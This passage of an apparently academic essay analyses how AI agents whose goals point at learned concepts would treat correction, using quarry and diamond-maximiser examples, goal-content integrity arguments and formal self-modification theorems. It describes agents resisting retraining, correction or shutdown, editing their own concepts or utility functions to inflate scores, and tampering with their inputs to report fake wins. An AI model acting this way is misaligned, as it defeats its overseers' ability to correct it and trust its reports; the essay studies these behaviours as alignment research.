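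The present-test agent breaks the assumption that an agent wants the same things before and after it learns. Neth states this assumption explicitly in *Rational Aversion to Information* and sets aside cases in which learning changes someone's utility function. When the present-test agent considers the assay, it sees that it might afterwards choose a mine by a test it doesn't use today. If it had a stored copy of today's test, the assumption would hold, and so would Good's conclusion. A free assay would then score 15, the same as no assay, so the agent would have no reason to take or refuse it.

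### Black stones

In mine B, a correction can only narrow the concept. Suppose we replace mine B with a third mine that holds 30 black stones. Black diamonds exist, but the present test requires a stone to be clear, so it rejects all 30. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that all of them are diamonds and a 50% chance that none are. The assayer charges the same fee, and if she finds that they are diamonds, the agent's concept widens to include black stones.

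| Plan | De dicto | Present test | Present kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig mine A untested | 10 | **10** | 10 |
| Dig the black stones untested | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Assay, then dig the better mine | **19** | 4.5 | **19** |

If the assay succeeds, the agent brings home 29 black diamonds, and if it fails, 9 clear ones from mine A. By the de dicto and present-kind rules, this comes to $0.5 \times 29 + 0.5 \times 9 = 19$. By the present test, the 29 black diamonds are worth nothing, so only the 9 clear ones count, and the score is 4.5. For the present-test agent, good news from the assayer is the worse outcome, because it would go and dig stones that fail today's test. (With a stored copy of the test it would dig mine A whatever she found, and score 9.)

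The de dicto agent refused to have mine B tested, but it is eager to test the black stones. For any given pile of stones, a wider concept can only raise its count and a narrower one can only lower it. So if it can't edit its concept, it welcomes learning that may widen the concept and avoids learning that may narrow it. The present-test agent refuses both kinds of correction because it gains nothing from a change to the test itself, though it might well pay for a survey of how many clear stones are in mine B. The present-kind agent accepts corrections in either direction, provided the information is worth the fee. Here the information is worth 5 stones, because a free assay would score 20 and digging the black stones untested would score 15.

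In this case the de dicto agent and the present-kind agent do the same thing, and an observer might conclude that both want to know the truth about black stones. Their behavior differs if both are certain in advance that the stones are diamonds. The present-kind agent then digs all 30 without an assay. The de dicto agent still pays the assayer and ends up with 29, because black stones don't count for it until its concept has changed.

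In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) trained simple agents that behave in much the same way. The agent moves around a small grid and has to learn whether it should be a banker or a doctor. It finds out by walking to one of its parents, and the first answer it gets is final. Reaching a pile of money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent has asked, it gives each career half weight. As in the de dicto rule with a single count, the score depends on the career the agent has learned by the end.

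In one version, the agent knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The designers treat the mother's answer as correct, so the agent could walk straight to the money and score 9.9. Instead it learns to visit the mother first and then go back for the money, which takes five steps and scores 9.5. In another version, the agent knows that both parents would answer "doctor". It goes straight to the money without asking, a plan it values at $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. It scores $-0.1$ by the doctor's standard, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as correct, when it could have scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

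When the parents disagree, the agent in effect chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. A de dicto miner could likewise choose what counts as diamond by choosing an assayer. Suppose a second assayer charges the same fee but certifies every stone as diamond, and the agent's concept changes to match whatever certificate it gets. The de dicto agent prefers her because the black stones are then sure to count, and it scores 29 instead of 19. The present-kind agent would score only 14.5 with her, so it is better off digging the black stones untested. For the de dicto agent, going to the second assayer is another way to edit its concept, though it looks like learning from the outside.

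### Assumptions behind the scores

The calculations assume that the honest assayer is always right and that the agent will use her result correctly. Neth argues that an agent should not be certain of the second assumption, and that an agent with enough doubt about how it will update its beliefs can rationally refuse even free information. Suppose the present-kind agent thinks it might misread the result for mine B and dig the wrong mine. If it misreads the result, it can expect only $0.7 \times 9 = 6.3$ diamonds. The assay is worth the fee only if the chance of a misreading is less than about 32%.

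The present-kind agent must also be able to doubt its own test. It can't get the 70% figure from the test alone, because all 15 stones pass. It needs a separate idea of what the test is supposed to detect, and evidence about how often the test goes wrong, such as a record of earlier stones that passed and turned out to be topaz. "The kind the concept refers to" must also pick out a definite kind, or $K$ would not be well defined.

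Another assumption is that the agent's concept affects the world only through what the agent counts and what it decides to do. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption about reward functions and point out that it can fail, since an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Similarly, if someone would lend a better drill only to agents that can recognise topaz, even the present-test agent might have a reason to accept the correction.

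The scores' most important assumption is that the agent foresees how its own concept will change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) relies on the same assumption in its theorems about self-modifying agents, and suggests relaxing it. The assumption matters most for the de dicto agent. If that agent didn't realise that retraining would change its concept, it would expect gravel to keep failing the test, and the plan to edit and dig gravel would score 0 instead of 1,000. It would also expect the assay to change nothing, so the assay plan would score 14. It would then dig mine B untested, like the present-test agent.

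## Which reading the goal-content integrity argument assumes

An agent that foresees how its concept will change can also try to stop the change. The best-known reason to expect this is the goal-content integrity argument. That argument concerns final goals in general, so applying it to a goal that points at a learned concept requires some extrapolation.

### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described several "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have. A drive is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions, and try to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. That attempt would lead almost all of them to protect their utility functions from modification, though a few would want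 to modify theirs.

Bostrom makes the argument in two sentences and doesn't mention utility functions. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. The agent has final goals now, and they concern the future.
2. The agent is more likely to act in the future to achieve its present final goals if it still has those goals then.
3. If it acts that way, it is more likely to achieve them.
4. An agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever makes it more likely to achieve its present final goals.
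5. So the agent has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to its final goals.

Almost everyone accepts some version of premise 4. Sharadin gives an example in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. If I want to stay dry, I have a reason to put up my umbrella, but not if it is full of holes or I want to get wet. What it takes to "promote" a goal is more controversial. Sharadin argues that neither of the two usual philosophical accounts can support the most alarming arguments of this type, which predict that capable agents will seize extreme amounts of resources. Premise 4 uses the simplest account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely.

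Premise 3 can fail. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines an agent, Sia, who has two buttons in front of her and wants only to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing either button makes her want only to push the other one. Sia should push the left button, even though this will change her goal, because otherwise she won't push it at all.

Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might change a goal to win the trust of potential partners, or because others care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

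The conclusion is also only that the agent has a reason to preserve its goals, and other reasons may outweigh it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one. An agent may also have several final goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of them without helping with the "final goal set", the agent's goals taken together.

 

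Even so, the argument has some formal support. Gallow supposes that we know nothing about Sia's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow finds that a rational Sia would then be biased towards keeping the desires she has, as Bostrom predicted, but finds no such bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

Recent work still uses the argument in much the same form. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats premise 2 almost word for word. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, which by default will want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goals. We know what tampering would involve if someone has spelled out in full what a paperclip is, but if the goal points at a learned concept of a paperclip, we first have to decide whether changing the concept changes the goal.

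### What it takes to still have a goal

Premise 2 compares a future in which the agent "still has those goals" with one in which it doesn't. When a goal points at a concept, whether the agent still has it can depend on the reading. Two changes from the earlier examples show this. In one, the agent retrains its diamond concept on gravel, and we can assume the concept then refers to something else. In the other, an assayer teaches the agent to tell white topaz from diamond.

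| Reading | What has to stay the same | After retraining on gravel | After learning to reject topaz |
|---|---|---|---|
| De dicto | The goal pointer | Same goal | Same goal |
| De re, present test | The test | Different goal | Different goal |
| De re, present kind | The kind referred to | Different goal | Same goal |

On the de dicto reading, the argument gives the agent a reason to protect only its goal pointer. Suppose an engineer at the quarry offers to either redirect the agent's goal from its diamond concept to its gravel concept, or leave the pointer alone and retrain the diamond concept to include gravel. Either way, the agent will spend the rest of the year looking after gravel. But after the first modification, nothing in the quarry will pass its diamond concept at the end of the year, so the plan scores 0, whereas ten million pieces will pass after the second. The agent would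 score 1,000 by refusing both and running its presses, so it should fight the first modification and welcome the second.

Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the presser's goals, and observes that every agent would have a reason to press it, whatever its goals. For the de dicto agent, retraining on gravel has nearly the same effect as pressing that button.

This doesn't make the de dicto agent easy to correct. Once its concept includes gravel, restoring the old concept would cut its score from ten million to a thousand at most, so the agent would resist an engineer who tried. It would be protecting its high score. To an onlooker it would seem to be protecting its goal, but the repair would leave that goal unchanged.

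On the present-test reading, the argument gives the agent a reason to protect its concept. An agent that sorts stones by a new test will collect fewer of the stones that pass the old one, so premise 2 holds. It holds even when the new test is better, so the agent has the same sort of reason to turn away the assayer, who would improve its test, as to turn away someone with mislabelled pictures of gravel, who would make it worse.

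That fits badly with what Bostrom writes next. He argues that improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, so many agents will seek cognitive enhancement and value many kinds of information. He adds in a footnote that information never has negative value in formal models. But it can for the present-test agent, since even a free assay of the black stones would lower its score from 10 to 5.

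The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. A present-test agent can still value faster computers, better drills and a survey of clear stones. Bostrom also allows that the formal models rest on idealisations, and that some agents have final goals that involve not knowing certain facts. But it would be strange if every agent with a learned concept were such an exception. Ordinary training can also shift many concepts in a neural network at once, so an agent that wanted to keep its test unchanged might have to avoid learning much about anything. A stored copy of the test would help, but then the agent would have two diamond concepts, one for its goal and another for everything else.

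The present-kind reading avoids this conflict. The agent keeps its goal as long as the goal refers to the same kind, so it can accept the topaz lesson and refuse the gravel pictures, in both cases because it wants its future self to be good at getting diamonds. Goal-content integrity and cognitive enhancement then support the same choices, as they seem to in Bostrom's paper.

However, this reading works only if there is a fact about which kind the concept refers to. Suppose an agent learned about diamonds entirely from mined stones, and someone now shows it one grown in a laboratory. Accepting the new stone is a correction if the agent's concept refers to a carbon structure, but it alters the goal if the concept refers to gems that formed underground. If there is no fact about which of these the concept refers to, the agent can't use premise 2 to work out which change to resist. A present-test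 agent avoids this difficulty because it can run its test on the stone.

People usually take the argument to show that an agent will resist changes to what it pursues. If the goal points at a learned concept, that conclusion requires a de re reading. The present-kind version of that reading gives the most sensible agent, while under the present-test version the agent also protects its mistakes.

### What Bostrom and Omohundro seem to have had in mind

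Bostrom doesn't distinguish these readings, but a few remarks suggest which one he would have chosen. He notes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are and want to be able to revise their beliefs about them as they learn about themselves. He contrasts this with cases in which people change the goals themselves, "not just our beliefs or interpretations of them". For example, someone who decides to have a child may not care much for children now but expects to come to value their own child for its own sake.

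This contrast makes sense only if an agent can misinterpret its own goal. On the present-test reading, the agent's current interpretation is the goal, so any change of interpretation changes the goal. On the de dicto reading, a new interpretation leaves the goal unchanged, but it can't be a discovery, because whatever the agent comes to count as diamond will be right. Only the present-kind reading allows the agent to be wrong about what its goal refers to. This evidence is limited, though, because the passage is about people, and Bostrom says that our beliefs about our goals may also need to change to suit how we present ourselves, which has little to do with whether those beliefs are correct.

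In a footnote that bears more directly on artificial agents, Bostrom discusses an agent that changes its ontology, the set of entities and properties its world model uses to describe the world. The diamond maximiser that learns about quarks is an example. He writes that such an agent might change its goal representation "in order to transpose its old representation into the new ontology", and cites a 2011 paper in which Peter de Blanc proposed a method for doing so.

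A de dicto agent would have nothing to transpose, because its pointer would still point to the concept in the new ontology, and its goal would be whatever the concept picked out there. The footnote makes sense only if something about the old goal should survive the change of ontology. It doesn't specify what should survive, and an agent could try to carry over either its old way of sorting stones or the kind it was sorting for.

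The same paper describes an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might go on using resources to check that it really has 32 and that they meet all the specifications. It could keep repeating these tests for smaller and smaller gains in confidence. A de dicto agent could become sure using fewer resources by widening its concept of a paperclip until almost anything qualifies. Bostrom doesn't consider that option. An agent can also keep checking because it worries that its paperclips are not really paperclips, although the mention of specifications might suggest a fixed test.

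He also imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own minds, so that it might make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. Consider two such agents, each of which wants as much as possible of what its own diamond concept picks out. One learned the concept from jewellery and the other from mislabelled gravel. If we go by the wording of their goals, they belong together. But if they had only one truck, they would fight over it, since one wants to fill it with diamonds and the other with gravel. The suggestion therefore sorts agents by what they are trying to achieve much better if we read their goals de re.

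Omohundro expected agents to protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems" from corruption. It isn't obvious which a learned concept belongs to. If the diamond concept is part of the utility function, retraining it on gravel is a modification. If it is a measuring instrument, like a gauge on a tank, the retraining is a corruption. Either way, the agent should prevent the retraining, so neither classification fits the de dicto reading. The gauge comparison also favours reading the goal as about the kind the concept currently picks out, because a gauge is supposed to measure something, and someone who cares about the fuel in the tank will let a mechanic recalibrate the gauge.

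### Restating the goal one level up

A defender of the argument could object that the de dicto agent has a perfectly stable goal too. It wants there to be many things at the end of the year that pass whatever test its diamond concept then uses. That goal doesn't change when the concept does. In the earlier notation, where $E(c_w,w)$ is the set of things in situation $w$ that pass the test the concept would have there, the goal is to maximise

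$$G(w)=|E(c_w,w)|$$

The bars denote the number of members in the set. A complete description of $w$ includes the state of the agent's concept, so $G$ assigns every situation a definite number and is the same function all year.

The objection is correct. Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function from possible worlds to numbers, and $G$ is such a function provided the worlds are described in enough detail to include the agent's concept. The argument therefore applies to $G$ as to any other goal. Suppose someone offers to turn the de dicto agent with the two mines into a present-kind agent. Left alone, it would edit its concept and score 1,000, whereas after the conversion it would pay the assayer, dig the better mine and score 12.5. So it has a strong reason to refuse, and we can't say that goal-content integrity fails for de dicto agents.

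But the restated argument no longer supports the predictions people want from it. We can expect an agent that will protect a goal about diamonds to keep making diamonds, but if we know only that it will protect $G$, we can't predict that it will make diamonds next year or object when someone retrains its concept. Its behavior depends on which concepts it can acquire and how much in the world would satisfy each one.

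The restatement also relies on a de re reading of its own. It holds fixed a relation between the world and the agent's later concept, and the agent has to represent that relation. Its world model might contain a concept of "my diamond concept", which could also change. If the diamond concept splits in two, the agent needs some way to decide which of the new concepts $G$ was about. We could restate the goal again, in terms of whatever "my diamond concept" comes to refer to, but the same problem would come up at the next level. The argument works only if, at some level, there is something that the agent's learning can't change.

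It is also easy to restate a changing goal as a fixed one. Take an agent that pursues diamonds in odd weeks and rubies in even weeks. We can describe it as having one fixed goal, to pursue whichever gem is assigned to the current week. We can even describe any behaviour as maximising a fixed function, one that gives a score of 1 to the history in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to every other. If goal preservation required only that some such description exist, no change in behaviour would count as a change of goal. $G$ is a more substantial goal, since we can use it to explain why the agent plans as it does and to predict what it would do if a larger quarry opened nearby. Even so, when somebody says that an agent's goal has stayed the same, we should ask how much of the agent could have changed without making the claim false.

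### The timing problem

So far we have assumed that a rational agent judges the future by the goals it has today. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The argument for goal preservation concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

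Suppose the agent's presses need attention every day from Monday to Friday, and on Tuesday night it drops its goal of making diamonds. On Monday and Tuesday it did everything the goal required. On Wednesday the presses stand idle, but the agent no longer wants diamonds, so this doesn't frustrate any of its goals. There seems to be no day on which it failed to take the means to its ends.

This somewhat resembles what philosophers call the "wide-scope" view of instrumental rationality. On that view, it is irrational to combine having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes three ways out of this combination, which are to intend the means, drop the end, or drop the belief. It also reports an objection that dropping the belief seems less rational than the other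 two. The de dicto agent has a further way out. If it believes that it must run its presses to get diamonds, it can retrain its concept until the belief is no longer true. It then keeps the end, in its own terms, without having to run a press.

One reply to the timing problem, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that the agent acted irrationally on Tuesday night, when it still wanted diamonds and knew that dropping the goal would mean having fewer of them. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal, as the agent would by selling its presses. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent fails to achieve the goal only after dropping it.

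Readers who discussed the paper online were mostly unconvinced. One gave the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that Marian is means-irrational when she makes this decision, because she knows that keeping her goal is a necessary means to painting the wall and doesn't take it. She may never fail at a goal she has at the time, but the critic doesn't think irrationality depends on failure, since plenty of people do everything right and still fail.

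This seems right if Marian wants a blue wall, because keeping her goal then matters only for its effect on the wall. If letting her goal lapse on the first day and pouring away the paint would each leave the wall half white, it is hard to see why only one should count against her. And if a neighbour had promised to finish the job, she could let the goal lapse without being irrational, because the wall would still end up blue.

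It would be different if Marian wanted the wall to be blue only for as long as she wants it blue. People do have wishes like that. Someone who plans to have dessert after dinner usually wants it only if they still feel like it by then, and wouldn't take a pill to make sure they do. The exception that Southan and colleagues make would be reasonable for an agent with such a conditional goal, so the disagreement seems to be about whether a final goal has this condition.

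Another reader put the contrast in symbols. Let $V_t$ be the agent's values at time $t$, let $t_0$ be the present, and let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$. An agent could maximise either of two sums:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

The first agent judges every future state by its present values, so it normally has a reason to keep them. The second judges each state by the values it will have at that time, so if it could, it would immediately replace its goals with ones that are very easy to achieve. It resembles the quarry agent, but it replaces its whole set of values, while the quarry agent changes one concept.

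Neither sum quite describes the agent that Southan and colleagues have in mind. That agent gains nothing by dropping its goal, and they claim only that means-rationality wouldn't forbid it to do so. The timing problem doesn't depend on short-sightedness, although other readers thought the agent must be short-sighted. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips today, but the second also makes the agent want cakes from tomorrow. An agent that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make should choose the first. The problem would still arise for an agent that foresees every missing paperclip, if those paperclips matter to it only while it still wants them.

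In the same discussion, Southan accepted as plausible that AI systems will have values of the first form. The reasons given were that humans are roughly like that, that current systems seem to be a bit like that too, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan replied that this is a different argument, with a narrower scope and more assumptions than Omohundro or Bostrom would want, because they meant their claims to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Southan also doesn't think it helps to say that some goals are deeper than others. Southan imagines Ally, an altruist, and Egon, an egoist, alongside an AI that wants to destroy buildings, and would want an explanation before agreeing that even Ally and Egon ought to protect their goals.

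Given that answer, the argument still holds for any agent that maximises the first sum, but we can't derive goal preservation from means-rationality alone. We must also assume that the agent's present goals cover times when it may no longer have them. Most writers on AI would probably say that this is what they mean by a final goal. It is still an assumption about the goal, as the de re reading is, and the two assumptions are separate. An agent can maximise $\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)$ and have present values that consist entirely of $G$. It would then guard its values against every change, including conversion into a present-kind agent, but would still retrain its diamond concept on gravel.

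## Formal results on agents that can change their own utility function

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues proved theorems about two kinds of agent: those that judge the future by their present values, and those that judge each moment by the values they will have by then. They wanted to formalise Omohundro's argument for goal preservation and find the cases where it fails. The agents in these theorems replace whole utility functions, while a diamond maximiser may change only one concept, so the results need some adapting to apply to it.

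### An agent that picks its next utility function

In the standard model, an agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts:

$$a_t=(\check{a}_t,\;u_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world at step $t$, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that wants to keep its utility function selects the one it already has.

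A utility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each history of world actions and observations. The agent discounts these numbers by a factor $\gamma$ per step and adds them up over all future steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, a point at the next step is worth 0.9 points now, and a point at the step after that is worth 0.81. No plan can be worth more than $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this case.

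The model also assumes modification independence, meaning that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility functions may depend on self-modifications. Two histories with the same world actions and observations get the same score, even if the agent rewrote itself in only one of them. Everitt and colleagues could instead have made the utility function penalize every self-modification, but some changes are useful, such as one that makes the agent's program run faster, and it may be hard to write a function that allows only those.

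The agent can make any change at any step, which is more than a real system could do. This exaggeration is deliberate, because if an agent with unlimited opportunities has no reason to harm itself, an agent with fewer shouldn't have one either.

### Three ways to value the future

To value a plan, the agent needs a utility function to score future steps and a prediction of its own future actions. Let $h_k$ be the history of world actions and observations up to step $k$. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$ be the average over possible futures if the agent expects its present policy (its rule for choosing actions) to stay in charge. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}$ be the average if it takes into account that a changed agent will act differently. The three value functions are then

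$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{hedonistic:} && \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
&\text{ignorant:} && \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
&\text{realistic:} && \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after that step. An ignorant agent scores everything by its present function, but overlooks that a change of function would change what it does. A realistic agent also uses its present function, and correctly predicts how its changed self would act. Everitt and colleagues summarise the differences as follows:

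| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to choose future actions | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Promotes it | The agent cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | The agent damages itself |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Discourages it | The agent resists modification |

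One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer hopes it will look for good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

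To put numbers on this, suppose the agent expects an average of 0.6 per step if it goes on playing well, and nothing once it stops trying to win. Suppose also that it can make one last good move, worth 0.6, in the same step as the switch. With $\gamma=0.9$, its options are worth:

| Value function | Keep the chess goal | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | **10** |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
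| Realistic | **6** | 0.6 |

### The three theorems

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. No utility function can give more than 1 per step, so a plan to adopt the function that always returns 1 achieves the maximum possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Other plans may be equally good, since an agent that already expected a utility of 1 at every step would gain nothing by switching.

After the switch, nothing the agent does in the world can lower its score. Everitt and colleagues suggest that in the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep that score, and could be hard to stop. The chess agent would only need to make sure that nobody restored its old utility function. But the agent might instead not care whether someone shuts it down, and the theorem doesn't determine which happens.

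Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two plans differ only in which utility function or policy the agent adopts next, the agent expects to take the same actions under both, so it predicts the same observations and scores them with the same utility function. It might therefore turn itself into a hopeless chess player, or damage its own circuits, while expecting to play as before.

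Theorem 16 says that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes if it starts out choosing optimally. When it acts, it also chooses its successor. If a successor would play worse after some observation that might come next, the agent could do better by keeping its present policy, and an optimal agent would do so. The successor must therefore also be optimal by the first utility function, and so must the successor's successor. (This argument requires the agent to give every possible observation some probability. Otherwise it could accept a successor that plays badly after an observation it considers impossible.)

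A change is "harmless" if the successor's actions are just as good by the original utility function, so the agent may still adopt a faster program or even a different utility function. The theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, because that would change the agent's observations and not its utility function.

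*Model-based Utility Functions* contains an earlier result of this kind, Proposition 4. Hibbard considers an agent that selects its next action and its next policy together, and proves that the agent will always keep its present policy. A strictly better replacement would have to be better after at least one possible observation. But the present policy would choose the best combination of action and next policy after that observation, so no replacement can be strictly better.

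Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since self-modification seems pointless otherwise. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. They prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is essentially non-modifying, whereas Hibbard's proposition shows only that some optimal policy is non-modifying. The difference matters for safety because Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents. Such an agent never sees self-modification as an improvement, so it stays as it is if it breaks ties in favor of its present policy, but it could ruin itself if it breaks them the other way.

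### Planners that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 is about perfect planners. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices may fall slightly short of the best. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent accepts any plan worth within 0.1 of the best one. It could choose successors that act perfectly for 44 steps and as badly as possible from then on. Discounted to the start, the bad period lowers the plan's value by at most $0.9^{44}\times 10\approx 0.097$, so the plan is acceptable. Measured from step 45, however, the potential loss is the full 10 points.

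If $\epsilon$ is the shortfall the agent allows at the start, the expected loss as seen from step $t$ can be as large as

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

up to a constant factor. This grows exponentially until there is nothing left to lose. It is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect planner will do this badly.

Errors in the utility function are less dangerous than errors in planning. If a perfect planner's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the planner loses at most $2\times 0.01/(1-0.9)=0.2$, however long it runs. If we treat the diamond concept as part of the utility function, a slightly inaccurate concept does limited harm as long as the planning is perfect. An imperfect planner could start with a perfect concept and still let it be ruined later, because damage far in the future seems negligible.

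### Reading the theorems as results about concepts

The hedonistic agent resembles an agent with a de dicto goal. It scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so, like the quarry agent, it can raise its score by changing the standard it uses for scoring.

The hedonistic agent expects to go on acting as before, while the quarry agent knows that it will leave its presses idle. This difference matters little, because Theorem 14 also holds for a version of the hedonistic agent that predicts its future actions correctly. Once the hedonistic agent's utility function always returns 1, it has nothing more to gain, but an agent whose concept includes gravel still wants as many pieces as possible, so it might start breaking them in half.

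A realistic agent resembles an agent with a de re goal, most closely a present-test agent that uses today's sorting rule as its utility function. Theorem 16 explains why this agent would turn away the assayer who wants to teach it about topaz, but it also shows that the agent needn't refuse every lesson. If there is no topaz within reach, learning to reject topaz would never change what the agent digs up, so the agent could allow the lesson.

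An ignorant agent is like a present-test agent that doesn't realise its concept will change. It would not object to a free assay of mine B, because it would expect to keep digging by its old test afterwards. This makes it easier both to correct and to damage. Everitt and colleagues' later study of reward tampering uses a grid world of rocks and diamonds, and finds that such an agent doesn't avoid the user who can correct its settings and ends up gathering diamonds.

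The same contrast arises when an AI system serves a person whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at $-100$, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each later exposure at $+100$. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that time will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps.

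A system that scores everything by Bob's initial preferences doesn't try to change them. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when they meet, it will feed him conspiracy theories permanently, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". The present-test agent that keeps making zirconia is locked in the same way. Carroll and colleagues add that including Bob's state of mind in the description of the world doesn't settle which version of Bob should judge the outcomes. The same difficulty arose when we restated the de dicto goal as a fixed function of the world and the agent's concept.

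### When retraining is not self-modification

The comparison between hedonistic agents and de dicto goals becomes less apt when we ask how the concept changes. Everitt and colleagues note that standard learning algorithms change their behaviour with experience but don't modify their policies in the model's sense, because they follow a single fixed rule that depends on the whole history.

We can describe a concept that changes through learning in the same way. In the first version of the quarry case, the agent retrains by looking at mislabelled pictures of gravel. Looking at a picture is a world action and the picture is an observation, so both are in the history. The agent could have one fixed utility function that counts the stones that fit whatever concept the history would produce. This function satisfies modification independence, and by Theorem 16 a realistic agent would protect it and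 would also look at the pictures. So an agent can be realistic in this technical sense and still have a de dicto goal.

The result is different if the agent edits the concept directly in its own files. The edit is then a self-modification, so the utility function can't depend on it. Suppose the presses stand idle all year in two histories and the agent makes the same observations in both, but in one it has edited its concept to include gravel. A de dicto goal would score the history with the edit at ten million and the other at zero, but modification independence requires the scores to be equal. The theorems therefore don't cover a de dicto goal if the agent can make such edits.

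Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes the agent's goal part of the state of the world and calls a goal "basic" if it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Hudson shows how to turn any basic goal into one that accepts updates from the agent's designers without losing performance. The new goal rewards each action as if the agent were going to refuse all updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. If we count the diamond concept as part of the goal, a de dicto goal isn't basic, because its score depends on the state of that concept. If we count the concept as part of the environment, the goal may be basic, but an update that protects the goal pointer could still leave the agent counting gravel as diamonds.

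### One concept for predicting and for valuing

In the 2016 model, an agent can replace its utility function and keep its beliefs. A goal that points at a learned concept can't be separated from beliefs this cleanly, because the concept is part of the agent's world model. An agent that learns to tell topaz from diamond will predict differently how stones behave and, if its goal points at its concept of diamond, will also value them differently.

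In their study of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues split modification independence into three assumptions. The reward function must not directly affect the world, must carry no information about what will happen next, and must score states of the world the same way regardless of which reward function is in force. If the agent is also unsure what laws govern its environment, those laws and the reward function must not influence each other or share a cause. A learned concept violates this last condition because the laws affect what the agent observes, and its observations shape the concept.

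This gives even a present-test agent a possible reason to accept the lesson about topaz. Topaz is softer than diamond, so diamonds in the same bag will scratch it until it is no longer clear. The agent wants clear stones, so it should keep the two apart. But if it has only one diamond concept, the lesson that would protect the topaz also stops the topaz from counting toward its goal. The agent has to weigh better predictions against a changed goal, and the outcome doesn't follow from Theorem 16.

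Hibbard argues that an agent can keep improving its predictions, even though Proposition 4 might seem to forbid this. The agent judges a new utility function by its predicted consequences but learns to predict from past observations, so learning can continue without the agent ever choosing it. This is a good answer when prediction and evaluation use separate parts of the agent, but when they share a concept, learning to predict can change the goal as a side effect.

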